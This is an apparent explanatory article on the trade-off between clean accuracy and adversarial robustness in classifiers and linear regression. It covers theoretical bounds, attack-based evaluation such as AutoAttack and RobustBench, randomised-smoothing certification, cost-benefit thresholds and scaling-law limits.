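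If the probability of a positive label changes at most in proportion to distance, a narrow island of width h can have only a weak majority, so erasing it, by giving it the same label as its surroundings, adds only about h² to the error on ordinary inputs. When h is below about √r, where r is the size of the perturbation, erasing the island gives a lower error under perturbation than keeping it. Training for robustness therefore favors erasing such islands, even though this reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

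From this, Zhang, Peng and Yang derive a trade-off curve. They allow the clean error to be up to b above the best possible, and calculate the lowest achievable robust error, also measured from the best clean error. In one case with a single input variable, this minimum is about √r when b is below r^(3/2). It then falls as r/b^(1/3), and levels off at r^(3/4) once b exceeds r^(3/4). With r = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, raising the allowed extra clean error from 0.001 to 0.03 reduces the robust error from 0.10 to 0.03. Allowing more clean error than that doesn't reduce the robust error further. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the curve was also flat, then falling, then flat again.

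These limits describe the worst distribution in a broad class, so a classifier may do better on a particular data set. Unlimited data removes only the error due to a shortage of data, and the error due to attacks remains. The limits depend on the assumption that the best answer may change back and forth on small scales. With limited data, the conflict can be quite small. In one example with n training examples and an attack radius of n^(−1/2), the robust error of the best clean classifiers is larger than necessary by a factor of about n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million examples, again ignoring constants.

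A result by Morris and colleagues puts an upper limit on the loss for a fixed data distribution as the perturbation size ε shrinks. It assumes that the classifier can take any shape and that one class clearly overtakes the other in probability across the best clean boundary. The best robust boundary then lies within a distance of order ε of the clean boundary if the clean boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if it has corners. Near the clean boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so moving it by a small distance m lowers clean accuracy only by order m². For a smooth boundary, the loss of clean accuracy is therefore at most of order ε². The extra cost of a slightly robust LQR controller is small for the same reason, because the nominal cost is also flat near its minimum.

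The striped example doesn't contradict this, because its stripes get narrower as ε shrinks, so the distribution isn't fixed. But the guarantee is hard to use with real data. Morris and colleagues require the number of examples to grow like 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the number of input dimensions. For ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that means at least 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants.

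### Exact curves for linear regression

For linear regression, researchers can calculate the whole curve. Regression predicts a number instead of a label, so the cost is a squared error. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that the input x consists of independent Gaussian features and that the true output is y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + w. Here ⟨x, θ₀⟩ is a weighted sum of the features with weights θ₀, and w is noise of variance σ². The predictor uses its own weights θ, so its clean risk, the average squared error on unperturbed inputs, is

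R = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where the double bars denote a vector's length.

An attacker who may move x by a distance of at most ε does best by moving it along θ, in whichever direction worsens the error. This shifts the prediction by ε‖θ‖, so an error of size |r| becomes |r| + ε‖θ‖. Squaring and averaging over the Gaussian errors gives the adversarial risk:

R + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖√R + ε²‖θ‖².

*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) has a formula of the same form for correlated features.

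The longer θ is, the more an attacker can achieve. But the most accurate predictor has θ = θ₀, and shortening θ from there reduces accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every optimal compromise between accuracy and robustness has the form θ = cθ₀, with c between 0 and 1. Such a predictor keeps the weights in the same proportions as in θ₀ and scales all of them down.

The table applies their formulas to the case they plot, where the noise and θ₀ both have size 1 after scaling for the number of features, and ε is 0.5.

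| Share of the true weights kept (c) | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.70 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The first step down the table raises the clean risk by 1% and lowers the adversarial risk by 6%. The last step raises the clean risk by 13% and lowers the adversarial risk by only 2%. Shrinking the weights further raises both risks. At c = 0, the predictor always outputs zero, so no attack can affect it, but both risks are 2.

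This curve is for a designer who knows θ₀ exactly, so unlimited data wouldn't remove the trade-off. The trade-off depends mainly on the assumption that the predictor is linear, so its sensitivity depends on the length of θ. It also depends on noise in the outputs. If σ is zero and ε is below √(2/π), or about 0.8, θ₀ minimizes both the clean and the adversarial risk, and the trade-off disappears. With any noise, scaling θ down slightly from θ₀ lowers the adversarial risk and barely raises the clean risk.

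A designer with limited data has to estimate the weights. Javanmard and colleagues calculate what adversarial training achieves when the numbers of examples and weights are both large and in a fixed ratio. The calculation reduces a problem with thousands of unknowns to one with five, and its predictions closely matched simulations with 1,000 weights. As the number of examples per weight grows, the trained predictors approach the best possible curve, so adversarial training is optimal for this problem when data are plentiful.

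When data are scarce, adversarial training can improve clean performance. With fewer examples than weights, ordinary training fits the noise and estimates the weights badly. Adversarial training adds ε‖θ‖ to every error, so it favours shorter weight vectors and fits less of the noise. With fewer examples than weights, a moderate ε lowered the clean risk, and the drop was steeper when there were nearly as many examples as weights. The benefit shrank only as the examples began to outnumber the weights. With ten examples per weight, a very small ε made almost no difference and a larger one quickly raised the clean risk.

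Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal in neural networks trained on handwritten digits. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples and reduced it on the full data set. An experiment on a small data set can therefore suggest that robustness doesn't affect clean accuracy, or even improves it, when more data would show a loss.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from labelled examples in their input. Here too, adversarial training leaves performance on ordinary inputs a fixed amount below the best possible, even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in the input, except in one special case.

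### When every accurate predictor is sharp

In all these examples, the accurate predictor changes its answer too much over short distances. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, turns this into a general theorem that doesn't require a particular data distribution. He warns that most earlier models have simple, often linear, best predictors, so their behaviour may not carry over to other problems.

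The idea is that a predictor can't be close to the right answer at two nearby points if its answers there are far apart. Suppose the true value is 5 and a small perturbation moves the prediction from 4 to 10. At least one of the two predictions must be wrong by 3 or more, whatever the true value is. Bahmani defines the sharpness L of a predictor as the average, over inputs, of the largest squared change that an allowed perturbation can cause in its output. When the risk is half the average squared error, he proves that every predictor satisfies

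clean risk + adversarial risk ≥ L/6.

He proves the same inequality for classifiers that output probabilities, using a standard loss. If a classifier outputs only a label and the risk is its error rate, the inequality uses the probability that an input lies within ε of the decision boundary instead of L/6.

If every predictor with nearly the lowest possible clean risk has a sharpness far above that risk, then no predictor's adversarial risk can come close to the lowest clean risk. A predictor that came close would be nearly optimal on clean inputs, because its clean risk can't exceed its adversarial risk. It would therefore be sharp, and by the inequality its adversarial risk would be too high to be close to the lowest clean risk. Bahmani summarises this by saying that if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, robustness requires giving up some accuracy.

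That summary goes slightly further than the inequality. The theorem shows that no predictor can be nearly as accurate under attack as the best predictor is without one, but it doesn't show that a different predictor would be more robust. In linear regression without noise, for example, the lowest clean risk is zero and θ₀ is sharp relative to that risk, so its adversarial risk can't be near zero. Yet for small ε, no other linear predictor does better under attack, so there is no trade-off. A trade-off also requires a smoother predictor that is more robust but less accurate, as in the table above.

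This theorem depends on the premise that no accurate predictor in the model class is smooth. Bahmani assumes that the data distribution is fully known, so more examples can't change the result. A larger class might change it, because that class could include a predictor that is both smooth and accurate.

He also gives a way to test the premise, based on comparing how much a predictor varies overall with how much it varies locally. An accurate predictor has to vary overall, or it couldn't follow the true outputs. For squared error, let C be the largest value, over the predictors in the class, of three times the variance of the output divided by L. Then

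adversarial risk + (C + 1) × clean risk ≥ (variance of the true outputs)/6.

If C is small, any predictor that varies enough to be useful must also vary locally, so the two risks can't both be low. But if the data form well-separated clusters and the class is flexible enough, a predictor can stay constant within each cluster and change only in the gaps between them. Then L is zero and C is infinite, so the inequality sets no useful limit.

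For linear regression with features of unit variance, Bahmani finds that robustness becomes impossible, in this sense, once ε is well above σ/‖θ₀‖. If the attacker can instead change each feature separately by up to ε, the threshold is about 1/√d for d features, provided the signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed. The task of Tsipras and colleagues has the same scale, with η equal to 3/√d and ε twice that. In both cases, the attacker chooses the sign of every change, so many individually negligible changes add up.

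### Floors instead of conserved totals

Several of these results limit a sum, so they resemble Bode's integral. Under the bound of Tsipras and colleagues with p = 0.95, 19 times the clean accuracy plus the robust accuracy can't exceed 19. Bahmani's inequalities give a lower bound on the sum of two risks. Morris and colleagues quote an inequality by Nakkiran, for linear classifiers on a particular task, in which the robust risk plus a power of the clean risk is at least 1.

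The striped example comes closest to a conserved total, because any classifier's natural error and robust error must add up to at least 100%. Each input can be paired with the one exactly ε away in the neighbouring stripe, which has the opposite label. A classifier either gets the second input wrong, which is a natural error, or gets it right, in which case an attacker can cause an error on the first input by moving it to the second. Averaging over all the pairs gives the bound. The classifier that follows the stripes has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, and the one that always answers "positive" has 50% for each, so both total exactly 100%. A classifier that follows the stripes over part of the interval and answers "positive" elsewhere also totals 100%, apart from a small effect where the two parts meet.

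But the total varies between designs, since a classifier that gets every stripe wrong has both errors at 100%. Bode's integral, under its conditions, has the same value even for badly designed controllers. The classifier results are closer in form to the entropy bound for nonlinear controllers, which also sets a minimum that a poor design can exceed.

Another difference is that, under the same conditions, Bode's total is zero for every stable plant, while a classifier's floor depends on the data, the perturbation set and sometimes the class of models. That floor can be 100%, as with the stripes, or zero, as when the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

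## How is the trade-off measured in classifiers?

Researchers can calculate an exact trade-off curve when they know the probabilities behind the data, as with stripes or Gaussian features. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so researchers have to train networks and measure their clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but robust accuracy is harder because researchers can't be certain they have found the worst allowed perturbation of each picture.

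### Why attacks overstate robustness

Testers estimate robust accuracy by attacking every picture and counting those that the network still classifies correctly. If an attack succeeds, the picture is vulnerable, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Each attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*.

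The instructions for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, include a small test of one network on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The network classified 46 correctly. After an attack by projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry and colleagues favoured, it classified 29 correctly, or 58%. A refined version of PGD reduced the same network's score to 27, and a second refinement reduced it to 26, or 52%.

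The error can be much larger and can change which network looks best. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained vision networks with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under the short attack but only 8.4% under the long one, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points, and scores under the short attack did not predict which ones would.

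The longer attack took about 19 times as much computing, so testers may be able to run it on only some networks. Huang and colleagues found that a network is more likely to be fragile if ten steps of the short attack push it much further towards a wrong answer than a single step does. The 11 networks chosen for the long attack by this measure were all among the 17 fragile ones, compared with 5 of the 11 with the best short-attack scores.

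More steps don't help if the gradient gives the attack no direction. This problem is known as gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as a defence concealing gradients while leaving the underlying weakness in place. Gradient masking can also happen by accident. PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. If that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers.

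*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so PGD hardly worked. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid such mistakes. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps and check at set points whether progress has stalled. If it has, they halve the step size and return to the best perturbation found so far.

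One of these two uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, for a correctly classified picture, this loss is

−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the network's three highest scores. Scores of 10, 8 and 5 give −0.4, and so do scores of 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000. The attack raises this value towards zero, where the runner-up catches up with the right label.

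The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed when a network masks them. It tries up to 5,000 random square-shaped changes per picture and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommended it as a minimal test for any new defence, since a stronger attack may still exist.

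Scores from AutoAttack aren't always comparable either. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to reduce computation, which raised the scores by about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests use unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attack implementations by how well they work under the same conditions.

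### The best scores on RobustBench

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to networks from many papers, using the same perturbation set for all networks tested on a given data set. For CIFAR-10, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full range. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is 4/255.

Croce and colleagues generally don't accept networks that behave randomly, have zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem before answering, because these features often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, and record the lowest robust accuracy found for each network.

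| Data set | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best robust network (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Best robust network (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024. The second-best ImageNet network has a robust accuracy of 59.56%, 0.12 points behind the best. The test uses 5,000 pictures, so the two networks differ by six pictures, too few to show which is more robust.

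Stronger attacks have changed the ranking on CIFAR-10. A network that uses MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations from its internal features, had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack alone. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, which put the network in second place. Another network's accuracy under attack fell from 71.28% to 64.20% on RobustBench when testers used perturbations computed for the network it was based on.

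### Comparing whole curves

In the table, the robust network's clean accuracy is 1.1 points lower than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points higher on ImageNet. These differences don't isolate the effect of robustness, because the robust networks are larger than the ordinary ones, and the one for CIFAR-10 also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

VanillaBench tries to correct for this by comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. Its measure, the nominal cost gap, is the clean accuracy of the ordinary network minus that of the robust one. The average gap ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks. Only two robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points.

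These gaps are still approximate. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. The gaps also depend on the training recipe. VanillaBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0% on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's own version scores 94.78%. Using one figure instead of the other would change the measured gap by more than a percentage point.

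Data can have an even larger effect. RobustBench includes three robust networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and extra pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two accuracies rise together, so these networks can't all lie on one trade-off curve. The trade-off may still exist, since each set of training pictures may have its own curve. The training methods also differed somewhat.

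To measure the trade-off, a researcher has to train a series of networks that differ in only one setting, such as the weight on robustness in a loss like TRADES or the size of the perturbations used in training. The data, the architecture and the amount of computing have to stay the same. The researcher then tests every network with the same perturbation set and the same attack, and plots robust accuracy against clean accuracy. If one training method's curve is above another's everywhere, that method is better whatever balance the user wants, but if the curves cross, the better method depends on the balance.

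Keeping the amount of computing equal is difficult. Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD takes ten forward and backward passes through the network for each training picture, plus another to update the parameters, so it needs about 11 times as much computing as ordinary training on the same number of pictures. A fair comparison would let the ordinary network use as much computing, for example by training for longer.

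Results also vary between training runs. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 52.10% ± 0.80 for one method on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. A half-point difference between two such curves may therefore be due to chance.

Another kind of curve plots one trained network's accuracy against the perturbation size ε used in testing. It starts at clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and can only fall as ε grows. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes to 1,024 images. The curve shows whether the network's robustness extends beyond the perturbation size used in training.

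Such a curve can also reveal a failed attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no network can get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy is above 10%, the attack has missed perturbations that exist.

### Certified accuracy

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no allowed perturbation changes a correct answer. One small network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the best attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the ordinary network.

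Randomised smoothing, which Bai and colleagues credit to Cohen and others (2019), is a widely used method for large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of a picture, runs the network on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The proof applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, A, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up, B. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

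R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)].

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The formula follows from the worst case. When an attacker moves the picture a distance r, its noisy copies move with it, and some are no longer classified as A. The number of these is greatest when the region labelled A ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The picture then starts Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations inside the boundary, and the attack moves it r/σ standard deviations closer. A's new probability is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same argument, B's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). A is guaranteed to stay more probable than B until these bounds are equal, at r = R.

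If pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Doubling σ would double R if the probabilities stayed the same, but heavier noise hides more of the image, so pA usually falls. If pA fell to 0.74 and pB rose to 0.26, doubling σ would leave R at about 0.64.

The exact value of pA is unknown, so the certifier estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same answer, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.99993. That bound limits R to about 3.8σ, so a large certified radius requires a large σ.

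A large σ also makes the smoothed classifier miss fine detail. Suppose that a narrow band of inputs has one label and its surroundings have another, like the islands in the data that robust training tends to erase. A noisy copy of a picture in the middle of the band has more than a 50% chance of staying inside only if the band is wider than 1.35σ. If the band is narrower, the smoothed classifier gives the surrounding label even if the underlying network labels every input in the band correctly.

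| σ | Largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify | Bands erased if narrower than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.35 |

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius R at least that large. Raising the noise level σ tends to lower clean accuracy but makes certificates at large radii possible, so changing σ moves the classifier along a trade-off curve.

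A certificate of this kind covers a different set of perturbations from the one RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. That is outside a radius of 0.64, so certified accuracy at 0.64 isn't directly comparable with RobustBench's robust accuracy.

### When is the robust network worth its cost?

Someone who has to choose between two networks also needs to know how often attacks occur. Suppose that the robust network loses a points of clean accuracy and gains b points of robust accuracy, and that attackers alter a share q of all inputs. Choosing the robust network loses a points on the share 1 − q and gains b points on the share q. It therefore gets more inputs right overall when

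q > a/(a + b).

If the ordinary network has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and the robust network has 85% and 55%, then the robust network loses 10 points of clean accuracy (a) and gains 55 points of robust accuracy (b). It is more accurate overall if attackers alter more than about 15% of inputs.

The table applies the rule to VanillaBench's averages, assuming the ordinary networks misclassify every attacked picture. The second benchmark limits the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

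| Benchmark | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 7.6 | 53.4% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 3.5 | 76.4% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 17.5 | 32.1% | 35% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 8.5 | 46.7% | 15% |

Some researchers combine the two accuracies into one score, which implicitly assumes a value of q. Robust Alignment ranks training methods by the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, which equals the overall accuracy when attackers alter half of all inputs. On CIFAR-10, this average puts SOVR (81.90% clean, 49.40% robust) 0.05 points ahead of AWP (81.11% and 50.09%). By the break-even rule, AWP would be ahead if attackers altered more than 53% of inputs. VanillaBench keeps the two accuracies separate because a single score hides information.

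Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) use a similar calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model does as well under attack as on clean inputs. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. Few robust networks come that close to the accuracy of ordinary ones, and real robust networks do worse under attack than on clean inputs.

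Attackers may also be weaker than those in benchmarks, who know everything about the network. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy would still classify about 63% of attacked inputs correctly. Even if no attack on the network with 85% clean accuracy succeeded, it would be the better choice only if attackers altered more than about 32% of inputs.

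Errors caused by an attacker may do more harm than ordinary ones, which favours robustness. A fraudster who tricks a lender's model into approving a loan can move the money abroad, while an honest borrower approved by mistake may repay it. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes a/(a + kb). For the 95% and 85% networks, it falls from 15% to 1.8% when k is 10.

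Raff and colleagues argue that many organisations can reduce attacks more cheaply by changing the system around the model than by training a robust model, which they estimate can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. Organisations can require a credit card to query the model, add rules written by people, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. They can also carefully check a random sample of predictions to learn how common attacks are.

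Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that attackers can take apart, where they consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences. Researchers who reverse-engineered the antivirus program Cylance found text they could add to malicious files to make the program classify them as safe. Restricting access to the program would not have helped, because the company sold it to home users.

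Their general conclusion rests mostly on judgement, because they estimated the likelihood of each type of attack instead of measuring it. The share of attacked inputs can also change. If attackers learn that an ordinary network is easy to fool and that they benefit from fooling it, they will probably attack it more often, so a rate that is low today may not stay low.

These measures have rough counterparts in control. An engineer can compute the peak sensitivity of a linear model exactly, but testers can usually only bound the robustness of a large network, using attacks for the upper bound and certification for the lower bound.

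| What it measures | Controller | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the worst perturbation | Peak sensitivity | Robust accuracy under the strongest known attack |
| Size of deviation the system can tolerate | Stability margin | Certified radius R |
| Nominal cost gap | Extra average cost compared with the optimal controller | Clean accuracy lost compared with a matched ordinary network |

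## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable, or does it come from limited data and models?

On the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be robust without losing clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. This may not be true of photographs. If pictures of cats and dogs lie far enough apart, a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust, and the loss seen in practice would come from how people train networks.

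### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in four data sets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For each picture, they found the most similar training picture with a different label. They defined the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Benchmarks often use the same measure to limit how much an attacker can change a picture.

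| Data set | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, every distance is at least three times the attack limit.

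Yang and colleagues then proved that classes this far apart allow a perfect classifier. Suppose any two possible pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier finds the possible picture nearest to the input and answers with that picture's class. If an attacker moves a picture by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the answer remains correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the largest change attackers are normally allowed to make.

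The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition because its features contain Gaussian noise, which can take any value, so the two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They also cite other researchers' calculations, in which the lowest possible robust error on standard data sets was zero at the usual attack limits.

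But the proof assumes that the designer knows every possible picture of each class, whereas real designers have only a sample. A new picture of a cat may be at least 0.220 from every training picture of a dog and still be closer to one of them than to any training picture of a cat. The distance measure also makes separation easy, since two pictures count as far apart if they differ enough in a single pixel. If all the pictures in a collection were at least 2r apart, then by the theorem a perfect robust classifier would exist even if the labels were random, although no method could learn to label new pictures. The theorem therefore removes one reason for thinking that the loss is unavoidable, but it does not show that anyone can avoid it with the data available.

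### Accurate and robust on the training pictures

Yang and colleagues also compared how well networks did on training pictures and on new ones. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 under a ten-step attack, a test that may overstate robustness. In these results, TRADES puts a weight of 6 on its second term, which penalises changes in the answer.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, training pictures | Robust accuracy, training pictures | Clean accuracy, test pictures | Robust accuracy, test pictures |
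|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 98.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 48.6% |

The robust networks were both accurate and robust on their training pictures, so they were large enough to combine the two. On new pictures, they lost most of their robustness and much of their clean accuracy. This suggests that the cause is a shortage of data, or training that makes poor use of it.

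Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a standard way to make networks do better on new data. It raised the TRADES network's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly raised its clean accuracy. On SVHN, a TRADES network with a weight of 3 gained 2 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of robust accuracy. Since dropout improved both accuracies, the original networks can't have been on the best possible trade-off curve. On CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training but slightly lowered its robust accuracy, and no robust network reached the clean accuracy of an ordinary one.

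### Why robustness needs more examples

Yang and colleagues cite a linear classification problem from Schmidt and others (2018) in which robustness requires more training data than accuracy alone. A calculation with Gaussian features shows how this can happen.

Suppose each input has 10,000 features. Each feature equals either the label y or −y, plus noise with a standard deviation of 6, and the learner doesn't know which features have the minus sign. The learner estimates each feature's sign by multiplying the feature by the label and averaging over the training examples, then uses these averages as weights. The attacker may change every feature by up to 0.5.

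| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | about 0% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | about 86% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

With one training example, the classifier's weights are mostly noise. The errors in 10,000 weights largely cancel on an ordinary input, so the classifier still does well, but an attacker can push every feature in whichever direction does harm, which makes the errors add up. More examples shrink the errors until an attacker can no longer exploit them. The trade-off then disappears because the most accurate weights are also the most robust.

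Unlabelled data can help in the same way. The classifier trained on one example could label 20 new inputs, with a 94% chance of making no mistakes. Averaging over those 20 inputs would then give a robust classifier, even though a person had labelled only one example. Yang and colleagues tested *robust self-training*, a method that can use unlabelled data, but they gave it only labelled pictures to keep the comparison fair. Without unlabelled data, it didn't close the gap.

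### How far more data and computing can go

For photographs, the largest study of added data is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, and used image generators of varying quality to make the pictures. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

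L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, while E remains however large they become. Better synthetic pictures change B and E, which lowers the loss. The formula also fitted results from two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it.

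Picture quality also affects how best to divide computing power between a larger network and more data. With the worst generator, the best use of ten times as much computing was to make the network about 5.4 times larger and the data set 1.9 times larger. With one of the best generators, the factors were 3.6 and 2.7. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. LLNL, the US laboratory where Bartoldson and colleagues work, reports that a network a third of the size beat the previous record after training on three times as much data. Their best network leads RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with about 74% robust accuracy.

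The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly from there and eventually level off near 90%. Even with unlimited perfect data, matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. That is up to a billion times more computation than the best network used. Since this estimate assumes unlimited data, a shortage of pictures can't be the whole explanation.

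This ceiling is extrapolated over many orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures, which could follow a different curve. The ceiling also applies only to robust accuracy. A network could stop at 90% robust accuracy and still label every unaltered picture correctly, so the formula doesn't prove that making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy.

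### Pictures that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small experiment to see how well people do on the same test. They showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. One horse, for example, now looked like a dog. The benchmark still counts "dog" as a wrong answer, so people also score only about 90%.

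Gaziv and others found that people are more easily fooled by pictures altered to fool a robust network than by pictures altered to fool an ordinary one. To change a robust network's answer, an attacker has to alter something that people also notice.

This qualifies the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. Photographs of horses and dogs in CIFAR-10 are at least 0.212 apart, but some horse pictures are within 0.031 of images that people would call dogs. The two classes, as people see them, are therefore much closer than the sampled photographs suggest. Yang and colleagues expected such cases to be too rare to appear in test sets, but an attacker searches for them.

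A classifier that always kept the original label could still get a perfect score. It would lose clean accuracy only if real photographs of dogs looked like the altered horses, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happens. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude instead that benchmarks should allow only changes that leave the correct label intact. This restriction would raise the human ceiling of 90%.

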